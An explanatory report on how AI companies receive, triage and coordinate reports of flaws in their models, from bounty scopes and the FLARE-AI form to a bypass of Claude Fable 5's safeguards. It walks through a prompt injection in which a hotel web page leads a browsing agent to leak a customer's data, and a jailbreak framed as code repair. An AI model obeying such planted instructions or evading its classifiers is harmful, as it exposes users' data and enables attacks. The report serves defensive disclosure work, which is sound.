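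Google moved its AI rules into a separate programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the rules cover, among others, attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters. They exclude prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues in themselves, although an injection that leaked a user's data would seem to qualify because of the leak. Google still wants reports of bad content, but through the feedback button in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the button records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. This removes much of the difficulty that Brown and Jaycox described ten months earlier.

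Microsoft treats security and content separately too, but handles both through its security response centre. It rates a prompt injection as critical if an attacker can take another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the user has to click something. Content problems get no severity rating. Staff decide only whether to investigate, based on how detailed the answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. Extracting a system prompt doesn't count as a vulnerability. The centre can't accept reports of child sexual abuse material and directs people to a separate form. Microsoft reviews each submission to its bounty for the Copilot assistant individually, and one that falls outside that bounty may still earn an award under the company's general policy.

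Meta still limits its bounty to privacy and security issues in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. Its main listed reasons for closing reports as invalid include ordinary software bugs and suggestions for new features. xAI asks people to email reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections to its AI safety team, and handles product security through a paid programme on HackerOne. A prompt injection that steals a customer's data is both a safety issue and a security issue, and xAI doesn't say which team handles it. This arrangement may have changed, since xAI's contact file had an expiry date of June 2026.

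The table applies these rules to the three reports from the first section. The companies might decide otherwise in practice.

| Company | Agent leaks the customer's data | Assistant gives the father conflicting answers | Hospital tester asks for looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty, if the attack works often enough | Possibly the case-by-case clause | No reward for suggested improvements |
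| Google | AI reward programme | Feedback button | Probably the feedback button |
| Microsoft | Security vulnerability | No matching category, but the list is open | No stated route |
| Meta | Bug bounty | Probably invalid, as an ordinary bug | Invalid, as a suggestion |
| xAI | Safety team or paid programme | Probably the safety team | No stated route |

Every company would accept the report of the leak. The father has a better case at OpenAI than he might expect, because his report describes a danger to a child and a simple remedy, which is to decide which rule comes first. The tester's request fits none of the bounties, and ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* quotes OpenAI's rule against rewarding general product improvements. That is reasonable, since she hasn't found anything to reward. But if a company closes her report without telling her where to apply,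 she will probably submit another.

### A scope statement for an invented company

HackerOne's *AI bug bounty* advises companies to start by listing every component they want people to test, including the services that an AI system can reach, and then to name the flaws that matter to their business. It suggests plain statements of what the system should not do, such as opening other people's data. The counts from the 264 vendors favour the same approach, since vendors agree most about flaws that they define by their outcome. The company that received the three reports could publish this:

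> Tell us about anything in our assistant, browsing agent or safeguards that breaks a rule we have published or could hurt someone. If you choose the wrong route, we will move your report. Use the security form if someone could read or change another person's data, make the agent act against its user's wishes, or get round a suspension. We may pay for these reports, whatever technique the attack uses. We may also pay for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, but please apply first. We give accepted testers a separate copy of the system to work on. Report other jailbreaks with the button under the answer. We don't pay for these, because we can't tell fairly who found which one first. If the answer could help someone cause mass harm, stop testing and use the security form, which only a few of our staff can read. Use the report button for wrong, biased or contradictory answers too.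 We don't pay for these reports, but the people who write our rules read those about health and safety first. If our limits block your work or you want different ones, use the access form, and please don't look for ways round the block in the meantime. Use the security form for flaws in another company's model or product. We will pass the report on if you agree, and tell you who has it. We don't investigate behaviour we intend, such as rude language that the user asked for, or answers that reveal our system prompt, which we publish. If you think the rule itself is wrong, use the report button. Don't send us sexual images of children or keep copies. Report them to the police or your national hotline. For anything else, use the security form. We will investigate if you can describe a plausible route to serious harm, even if we don't yet know how to fix it. If we decline, we will tell you why,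 and you can ask a second person to look.

The hotel customer would use the first route, the father the fourth and the hospital tester the fifth. The ninth clause resembles OpenAI's but drops the requirement for a specific remedy. The company will therefore receive some reports it can do little about, and a small firm might have to restore the requirement if its staff couldn't keep up.

The sixth clause matters most for companies that deploy somebody else's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either forward reports to the developer or say which AI services they use, so that reporters can contact those services directly. Groq, which runs AI models for other businesses, excludes reports that concern only jailbreaks or harmful answers. A company that can't retrain a model has some excuse for excluding these reports, but the model's developer still needs them.

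An attacker would learn little from this statement. Clause 3 reveals that single jailbreaks are common, which anyone who has tried a few already knows. The separate copy in clause 2 should also help the company tell accepted testers from attackers, because testers have no reason to try jailbreaks on the public system.

The company should not publish a list of known but unfixed flaws, because it would be very useful to an attacker. Without the list, some researchers will spend days on a flaw that somebody else has already reported. When they report it, the company can at least tell them promptly that the flaw is already known, without describing the earlier report.

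## What a report should contain and where it should go

The company's scope statement directs the hotel customer to its security form. If the form is a single empty box, she may write only that the agent gave her details to a stranger, and staff will have to ask her for the rest. If it has 50 questions, she may give up halfway. Even a complete report to one company doesn't warn the others, whose agents may be vulnerable to the same hostile page.

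In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared infrastructure to deal with such problems. FLARE-AI is a working attempt to build it. It is a common reporting form, and the definitions of "flaw" and "incident" used here come from it.

### What existing forms collect

Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of the best-known systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Anthropic and Google each ran one, and OpenAI ran two. Three belonged to organisations that deal with security problems across many companies: CERT/CC, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and MITRE (a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems). The rest were 0DIN, three public databases of AI failures, and a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD framework has no public form yet.

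Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | 4 | 7 |
| Google's AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| Anthropic's vulnerability form | 5 | 9–20 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 |
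| MITRE | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

Longer forms don't collect proportionally more information. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 of the kinds of information the researchers looked for, while OpenAI's has 7 fields and covers 11. The researchers reviewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so the comparison leaves out OpenAI's later Safety Bug Bounty.

Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and others came from coordinators, incident databases and bounty platforms. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and ran into unclear terms and questions they couldn't answer. People who send reports wanted few questions, while people who receive them wanted a lot of detail. None of the groups consisted of ordinary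 users like the father, so the form may suit professionals better than it suits him.

### The details that developers most often lack

A report that "Claude leaked my data" gives Anthropic little help in finding the fault. Claude comes in several model families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking. People use it on Anthropic's website, through an API (a connection for other companies' software), or inside a product such as Cursor. A fault may appear in only one of these combinations. If it appears only inside Cursor, the cause may be in Cursor's own software, which Anthropic can't repair. The reporter's country also matters because legal duties vary by country, and developers asked for it partly to meet their obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act. But most of the 12 reporting systems collected only the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

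Users often can't see which version they are using. The hotel customer can instead give the exact time and a session identifier, the number under which the company stores her conversation, so that staff can look up the version in their logs. If the company lets her open the form from inside the conversation, it can fill in these details automatically.

Only the forms from Google and CERT/CC had a question about whether the flaw was already public. The people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this to set priorities. If instructions for an attack are already on social media, keeping the report confidential protects nobody, and the company may have to switch off a tool the same day.

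### The hotel customer fills in the form

On FLARE-AI, the hotel customer first answers three yes-or-no questions. She answers yes when asked whether the flaw has already caused harm, because the agent gave away her data, and yes when asked whether someone with bad intent could use it. She answers no when asked whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers classify the report as a security incident, and the form then shows only the fields that apply to one.

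If she had stopped the agent before it sent anything, she would have answered no to the first question and filed a vulnerability report. The father would probably answer no to all three and file a hazard report. The form has no report type for the hospital tester's request.

The customer then has to complete six fields. Her entries might look like this:

| Required field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | A pseudonym, with an email address if she wants a reply |
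| System | The company's browsing agent, on its website, version unknown |
| Type of flaw | Prompt injection |
| Description | "I asked the agent to compare hotels. One page contained instructions for AI agents. The agent followed them and sent my name and home city to the page's owner. I expected it to ignore them." |
| Impact | Loss of privacy |
| Time | The date, hour and time zone in her log |

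Reporters can easily forget to say what behaviour they expected, as she does in the last sentence of her description. Several academics wanted reports to include this, since staff may not otherwise see what is wrong. The father's report would need it because either of the assistant's two answers looks reasonable on its own.

The optional fields bring the total to as many as 30. They include the session identifier, the steps that reproduce the flaw, the reporter's location, evidence files, and whether the flaw is public. Developers most need some of these details, but Longpre and colleagues made them optional to keep people from abandoning the form. A company that uses a similar form should at least put the questions about the reporter's location and whether the flaw is public first among the optional ones.

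A count of attempts is especially useful for an AI flaw. Suppose the customer repeats her request ten times with an invented name and city, and the agent leaks them three times. If the true rate is about 30%, a developer who makes ten attempts under the same conditions has about a 3% chance of seeing no leak (0.7 to the power of 10). A developer who sees none can suspect that the conditions differ, perhaps because the page has changed. The customer shouldn't feel obliged to make these attempts, though, because the company can make them more safely.

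She should put the hostile page's text in an attached file and label it clearly. If staff use an AI model to sort their mail, instructions in the report could mislead that model too. The company should set up its sorting tool assuming that some reports will contain such instructions.

Academics doubted that an outsider could tell whether a fault came from training data or from a system prompt, so the customer can leave the cause unspecified. Some also pointed out that a fault may be minor for one person but severe for society, and the form now has separate severity ratings for individuals and society. The customer's leak did her little harm, but the same leak affecting millions of users would be a serious breach.

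FLARE-AI turns her answers into a machine-readable report, in which each answer has a fixed label so that other organisations' software can process it without anyone retyping it. It can also convert the report to the categories a particular recipient uses.

Staff still have to read a report's description, because the labelled fields can be wrong. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, a researcher describes copying part of two OpenAI models called ada and babbage, but the field for the affected system contains GPT-3.5-Turbo. Software would still send this report to the right company, but an engineer who read only that field might start with the wrong model.

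Finally, the customer downloads the report and chooses its recipients from a list of developers, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases. The form preselects those that seem relevant, and she can change the selection. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that informing a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. But the system they released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, so the customer might still have had to send most copies herself.

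It is not known whether FLARE-AI leads people to report more flaws. When the paper appeared, Longpre and colleagues had not measured FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates, triage speed or coordination. The launch announcement gives no usage figures, and none seem to have appeared since. The trials with security researchers are evidence only that experts can complete the form.

### Why illegal images need a separate route

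If the answer to the third question is yes, the ordinary process ends, because merely holding sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, may be a crime regardless of intention, which lawyers call strict liability. A form that forwarded such an image to a dozen organisations would spread the image and expose each of them to the same legal risk.

Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material in its form, although Google had a separate route for illegal content. Child-safety experts warned that people might report this material under "harms to children" or human rights instead of sexual content, so FLARE-AI now shows its guidance when a user selects any of several categories.

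The experts recommended sending the evidence, including the prompts, to a specialised body such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain or the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States. The 2025 news story *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains that the American centre's staff review the reports companies send to its CyberTipline and forward them to the police. Prompts need the same care as images because someone who reads a working prompt may be able to produce more images.

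If the report goes only to a hotline, however, the developer may not learn that its model produces such images. Some experts suggested a second notice that identifies the affected model but contains no evidence. The invented company could accept a notice with three fields: the model, the time, and the hotline's reference number. It should allow no free text or attachments, and have a lawyer check the procedure first. Staff also need instructions in case someone sends an image anyway, since forwarding it to a colleague for a second opinion could itself be an offence.

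### When the flaw belongs to more than one company

The hotel customer's report has an obvious destination because the same company built the model and the agent. Suppose she had used a travel site's assistant that ran on that company's model. The site could, within hours, disconnect the tool that sent her data, but only the developer could retrain the model, and it might know nothing about the site's tool. Both companies need the report, but the customer probably knows only the name of the travel site.

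The site should therefore forward her report and add what she couldn't know, such as the model version and the tool's permissions. It should remove her name and home city first, unless the developer needs them to find the conversation.

| Where the fault seems to lie | Who needs the report |
|---|---|
| The product's own tools, instructions or settings | The deployer |
| A supplier's model | The deployer and the model's developer |
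| Models from several developers | Each developer, or a coordinator who can reach them |
| A component that many products use | The people who maintain it, and a coordinator |
| The reporter can't tell | The company whose name is on the product |

A coordinator becomes more useful as the number of products grows. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products that use it. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the university's software institute, notes that a reporter who spots a problem in one system doesn't check whether other vendors' systems have it too.

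CERT/CC, which belongs to the same institute, can do that through its case-handling platform, VINCE, which FLARE-AI connects to. Specialists there review a report and, if it warrants the effort, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators (firms that build other companies' models into their products). They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, its identifier in the software industry's shared catalogue of vulnerabilities, so that everyone who uses the affected model can look up the same entry. This would work for the customer's prompt injection, but the catalogue excludes flaws like the father's conflicting answers.

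Developers could also warn one another directly, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that they share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI developers, gives some of the reasons in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Companies hold back when they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage, and when they are unsure what the law lets them share. A company that warns a rival about a jailbreak usually admits that its own safeguards failed. Its lawyers may also worry about competition law, which restricts what rivals can tell each other.

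The Forum has tried to remove some of these obstacles. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Six companies took part in the first stage: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A recipient may use what it learns only for listed safety or security purposes, such as improving its safeguards or testing its models.

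The Frontier Model Forum reported in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members have exchanged individual vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. It says this led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't say how many flaws the companies shared or how quickly they fixed them, so outsiders can't verify the benefits. The secrecy may also explain why Longpre and colleagues saw so little sharing.

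An outside reporter can't rely on the agreement, which is voluntary and concentrates on large-scale risks to public safety. A member therefore has no evident duty to pass on the hotel customer's complaint, and the father's complaint falls outside all three categories. Some developers, such as xAI, were not among the six companies, though the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Such a scale could make it easier for one company to judge another's warning.

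A broader proposal would include many of the companies that deploy AI. In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations convened by the chipmaker Nvidia published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and the exchange would promptly notify anyone affected. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, expects near misses to be the most valuable part. An agent that tries to exceed its permissions and fails causes no breach and leaves nothing to patch, so other companies running similar agents never hear about it. SAFE was still a proposal, and its backers were asking for help writing the rules.

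Until such arrangements cover more companies, the invented company will have to forward reports itself, as its scope statement promises. If a reporter refuses permission or doesn't answer, the company can still warn other developers about the type of flaw without including the reporter's words or identity. The customer should also contact CERT/CC herself if she has reason to think that other companies' agents would do what the same page says.

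### Who keeps the copies

A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 would require the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to maintain a central database of AI flaws. Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that FLARE-AI's lead developers expect this to push companies to fix problems and to let users compare systems.

Such a database would also attract attackers, a risk that FLARE-AI avoids by keeping no copies by default. The customer can create and download her report without identifying herself or sending it to anyone. If she does send it, each recipient gets a copy and could leak it. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report before the developer fixes the flaw. The risk of a leak is then 1% with one recipient and about 11% with 12. She should therefore choose only recipients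 who can fix the flaw or warn someone who can, even though the form makes it easy to select them all.

The drawback of storing nothing is that if 40 people report the same fault to different companies, nobody can tell from FLARE-AI that the reports are related. Longpre and colleagues also describe functions that would let recipients retrieve, filter and export reports in bulk. These functions require someone to store the reports, so a coordinator who adopts them takes on the risk that the default design avoids.

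Their design makes a useful compromise by giving recipients different amounts of detail. Developers receive the full technical report, while incident databases receive only information fit for the public. A coordinator could apply the same idea to its own records. It could keep a searchable index of affected models, broad types of flaw and contact details, and separately store the steps for reproducing each flaw, with access limited to staff handling the case. An intruder who stole the index would learn that a browsing agent had a prompt injection flaw, which they could easily have guessed, but not what to write on a hotel's web page to exploit it.

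## Checking reports and coping with large numbers of them

Suppose 40 reports reach the invented company's security form in the week that the hotel customer writes. A programmer who sorts security reports for Node.js, widely used software for running web servers, writes in Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026) that 20 to 40 arrive each week, almost all of them written by AI. *Agents vs. agents*, the software firm Elastic's account of its own bounty, puts the work at 30 to 60 minutes of a senior engineer's time per report. At that rate, the 40 reports would occupy one engineer for half a week to a full week, before any repairs.

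### The steps of triage

Staff should acknowledge each report when it arrives and quickly check it for anything urgent. Anthropic (2026) promised an acknowledgement within three business days under the disclosure policy it used until May. Staff then remove duplicates, reproduce the fault, find its owner and answer the reporter.

If three other people have reported the same hotel page, staff should attach their reports to the customer's instead of deleting them, because they may show that the fault affects other versions. Duplicates have become more common because several researchers now run AI tools over the same published code, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), an account by HackerOne's head of operations. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers bugs found by AI to be practically public already, according to Adventures in Nodeland. Duplicates are therefore a reason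 to hurry, but they are weaker evidence that the flaw is real, since four people who used the same tool may all have copied its mistake.

To reproduce the leak, staff load a saved copy of the page into a test version of the agent, using an invented customer's details. They need to isolate the test because they are following a stranger's instructions for an attack. Elastic tests reports on temporary machines that shut down automatically after 30 minutes, and the part that runs the stranger's steps has no internet access. About half of its attempts confirm the reported flaw. The rest often fail because the researcher tested an old version, or show that the product is working as intended.

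One named person on the team that owns the browsing tool should then accept the report, because otherwise two teams can each assume that the other is handling it.

The answer should tell the reporter what the company decided, why, and how to object. "We saw no leak in 100 attempts on the current version" is more useful than "not reproducible", because the customer can reply that she used an older version. But an attacker with 50 guesses about how to hijack the agent could submit them all as reports and learn from the replies which ones work. Staff should therefore confirm only what a reporter has demonstrated, and not finish a half-working attack for the reporter.

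### When a fault happens only some of the time

OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The number of attempts makes a large difference, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it.

Suppose an agent leaks data in 30% of runs. If staff make ten attempts and accept the report when they see five or more leaks, the report will pass by luck about 15% of the time. If they make 30 attempts and require 15 leaks, it will pass less than 2% of the time. More attempts don't help much when the true rate is exactly at the 50% threshold. The report then passes the shorter test 62% of the time and the longer one 57%.

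Reporters can also choose which results to send. A researcher who runs the ten-attempt test five times on the 30% flaw has about a 56% chance of getting at least one pass. Staff should therefore make their own attempts, or at least ask how many the researcher made in total.

A 50% threshold is a reasonable condition for payment, because it gives researchers a clear target and spares staff long arguments about flukes, but it is a poor way to decide which flaws deserve attention. A report of a page that hijacks one visiting agent in 200 and then empties the user's bank account would almost certainly fail the test, while a report of a page that reliably makes agents reveal their users' preferred language would pass. The attacker has to plant the first page only once, and if 10,000 agents visit it, about 50 people lose their money.

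The company should lower the required failure rate as the possible harm grows. For the gravest harms, it should ask only for evidence that the failure happened once, which its own logs may provide. If the log of the reporter's session shows the transfer, staff already know that the fault exists, and further runs can measure how often it occurs. Without a log, they would need about 600 runs with no failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 200 (0.995 to the power of 600 is about 0.05). At a hypothetical ten cents a run, that would cost $60.

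### The flood of reports in 2026

Most of the figures on the recent surge in reports concern ordinary software, whose code AI tools can search for mistakes. AI companies run a lot of ordinary software too, and the people sending these reports can use those companies' reporting forms.

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions to the company, which collects reports of flaws in WordPress websites, have grown by 453% since October 2025. About 66% of its reports now come from researchers who say they used AI, up from 16% when it began tracking this. HackerOne had its busiest quarter on record from July to September, with 130% more reports than a year earlier and 22% more than in the previous quarter.

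Some of these reports are worthless, and others are valid but too numerous for anyone to fix. The volunteers and staff behind curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, met both problems within a few months. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, notes that the share of curl's reports describing a real vulnerability fell below 5%. LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, tried. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, and curl closed its bug bounty at the end of January.

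When curl returned to HackerOne in March, the junk reports had almost stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that about 15% or 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, and that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Better AI models had appeared within weeks of the bounty's closure, so these figures don't show whether the models or the closure improved the reports. In the time it once took to receive 100 reports with at most five real vulnerabilities, curl now received about 200 reports with about 31 real ones. Filtering was no longer enough, because even a perfect filter would have left the developers with at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix.

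In July the curl developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced the month-long break and exempted only customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg's follow-up, *What the bliss taught us* (2026), says the developers were greatly relieved and no emergency arose. But he wrote it on the day the form reopened, and admitted he couldn't yet know whether attackers had used the time. A company whose agents handle customers' data can't responsibly close its form for a month, because attackers can search for the same flaws with the same tools as the people who report them.

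Two other programmes closed for different reasons. Automated submissions overwhelmed Google's open-source programme, and the vast majority were invalid, according to *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026). Google, which has promised an update in early 2027, needed a better way to filter reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid for flaws found in shared open-source software, paused its payments because flaws were being found faster than they could be fixed, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The open-source projects needed more people to write fixes.

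There is less evidence about reports on AI systems. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026) that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%, while the number of programmes that accept them had doubled in two years. If both figures cover the same period, each programme now receives about 60% more valid reports on average. AI companies should therefore plan for more repairs as well as more junk reports.

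### What a filter keeps and what it loses

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, 50 of them valid, and a filter keeps 90% of the valid reports and 10% of the invalid ones. Staff then have 140 reports to read, of which 45 are valid. At an hour per report, which is Elastic's upper figure, the filter saves 860 hours. But it also discards five valid reports, and the people who sent them may then publish them.

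The same filter does more damage when the reports are better. The second row of the table is close to curl's recent experience. The third row uses the middle of the 60% to 80% range that HackerOne's product page *Hai Triage* gives for the share of invalid submissions.

| Valid reports in 1,000 | Reports left to read | Valid among them | Valid reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 140 | 45 | 5 |
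| 150 | 220 | 135 | 15 |
| 300 | 340 | 270 | 30 |

A company that tuned its filter on junk reports from 2025 should therefore test it again. Checking a sample of the rejected reports is slow. In the first row, staff who read a random tenth of the 860 rejects would find no valid report about 59% of the time. They would learn more by running the filter on old reports that people have already judged.

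Elastic did this with 764 old reports, and its AI agent agreed with the human decision 85% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the agent works, because if only 5% of reports are valid, a filter that rejects everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time. Elastic also measured the share of reports endorsed by its agent that people had accepted, and raised it from 52% to 68% on a sample of 300. It didn't publish the share of valid reports that the agent rejects, which honest reporters would want to know.

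Elastic limits the damage by having a person make the final decision on every report its agent reads. The agent's work costs about $2 per report. But HackerOne's AI screens the reports first, and those it holds back never reach Elastic's agent. Across its platform, HackerOne now lets agents close clear cases such as spam and duplicates. These agents process nearly half of all reports, and HackerOne says they are at least as accurate as its analysts on these simple decisions. If a reporter comments on a closed report, the report goes back to a person.

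Elastic's agent can't reply to reporters or approve rewards, so instructions planted in a report can produce only a misleading internal note. Ordinary exaggeration was also a problem because, in over 30% of analyses, early versions adopted the reporter's description without checking it. Elastic added a second AI reviewer that assesses each report before seeing the first reviewer's assessment, and a person takes over if the two assessments fundamentally disagree.

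### Whom each remedy shuts out

Many programmes now demand a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google has told researchers who test Chrome and Android that it prefers concise reports with little more than a reproducer (a file or script that triggers the bug). Requiring a demonstration stops people from sending an AI model's unchecked guesses, but AI models write demonstrations too. *Copilot or Culprit?* found that maintainers reject about 24% of AI-generated reproducers and 5% of others. The rule also excludes people who saw a rare fault once, and it would force the hotel customer to repeat an attack on herself. It also makes the queue of reports more valuable to a thief, because the reports contain working attacks instead of just descriptions.

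Reputation limits restrict people with a poor record or none. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) explains that a researcher's "signal" on HackerOne depends on the ratio of verified to unverified reports. GitHub (2026) began requiring a minimum signal in its public programme on 27 July, but allows newcomers up to four submissions without it. If each submission has a 16% chance of success, about the rate at curl, about half of the newcomers who use all four will have no success. Luck matters even for careful researchers, because reviewers don't always judge consistently, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) calls for more consistent and explainable decisions. The limit affects a growing group, since Intigriti, another bounty platform, has seen a sharp rise in first-time submitters since September 2025.

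GitHub opened a permanent invitation-only programme at the same time, with faster answers and three to four times the pay. A researcher qualifies with one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub uses its public programme to find people to invite, which gives newcomers a way in that an invitation-only programme alone would not.

A refundable deposit would discourage mass submissions without taking reporters' history into account. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and an invalid one forfeits $20. Someone who submits raw AI output with a 2% chance of success would gain an average of $10 per report without the deposit and lose about $10 with it. A careful newcomer with a 50% chance would still gain an average of $240. But the father who reported the paracetamol answers expects no reward, so a deposit could only cost him money.

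AI triage doesn't stop anyone from submitting a report, but it may treat unusual reports badly. Elastic's agent requires stronger evidence for types of flaw that staff have rarely accepted. This works for familiar bugs but could count against reports of a new kind of AI failure. Polished writing also no longer helps to identify good reports. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that good writing used to accompany careful analysis, but inexperienced or hostile senders can now produce it too.

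| Remedy | Honest newcomers it shuts out | How to let them in |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | People who saw a fault once or have no technical skill | Accept the time and session identifier instead |
| Reputation limits | People whose first few reports fail | Don't count careful mistakes against them |
| Deposits | People who expect no reward or can't pay | Waive the deposit for unpaid reports |
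| Invitation only | Everyone the company doesn't know | Keep a public form beside it |
| AI triage | People whose reports look unlike earlier valid ones | Send a report to a person if its author objects |

The invented company should attach its strictest conditions to payment and leave reporting open. HackerOne similarly now requires identity checks for bounties but not for programmes that don't pay. The company could ask for a proof of concept before paying for a report of a leak, but still read an account like the hotel customer's from someone who has only a log entry. The report button under each answer should have no conditions, since nobody earns money by pressing it.

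### Signs of a failing queue

A queue can fail while staff work hard and the average answer stays fast. If 40 reports arrive each week and staff close 35, 260 will be waiting after a year, and a new one will wait more than seven weeks for its turn. The company should watch for these signs:

- The oldest unanswered report gets older every week, even if the average waiting time looks good, which can happen when staff pick the easy cases first.
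- Confirmed flaws wait longer for repair than reports wait for triage. More filtering won't help, and the company needs more engineers or a way to switch off the faulty feature.
- New people keep reporting a flaw that staff confirmed weeks ago. Attackers have probably had time to find it as well.
- Staff often reverse a decision when a reporter objects, so the filter or the people using it are rejecting too much.
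- Reporters publish before they have received an answer.
- Engineers drop their other work. Stenberg noticed during the July break that curl's developers could return to parts of the code they had neglected.
- Plausible but false reports about one product suddenly multiply. An attacker who is already exploiting a flaw there gains time while the genuine report waits behind them, so staff should check that product's logs before they finish reading the queue.

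## Judging how serious a bypass is: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Staff who have confirmed a report still have to decide how urgent it is, because the flaw can be minor enough to wait for next month's update or serious enough to justify switching off the product the same afternoon. Software firms have had a common scale for this since 2005. AI companies had none in June 2026, when Anthropic, Amazon and the US government had to judge how serious a bypass of the safeguards on a new model, Claude Fable 5, was. The public couldn't use the model for almost three weeks while they argued.

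### From the launch to the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers meant to prevent users from accessing the dangerous abilities. Internal and external testers had spent 1,000 hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

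Researchers at Amazon then found that Fable 5 would reveal vulnerabilities in software if they presented the task as ordinary repair work. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability.

On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and under American rules, giving it to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

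On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. His department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Who knew about the bypass, and when

The order came only three days after the launch. If Amazon began testing after the launch, its researchers found the bypass, wrote it up and told both Anthropic and the government in those three days. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone. But it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, or why it had tested the safeguards.

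| Who learned of the bypass | From whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apparently Amazon | Unknown, but probably before the order |
| Katie Moussouris, an outside expert | Anthropic, in private | Probably before the order |
| The White House | Amazon, partly through Jassy's call | By 12 June |
| Fable 5's users | Anthropic's notice of the suspension | 12 June |
| The public, in more detail | Moussouris's account | 15 June |

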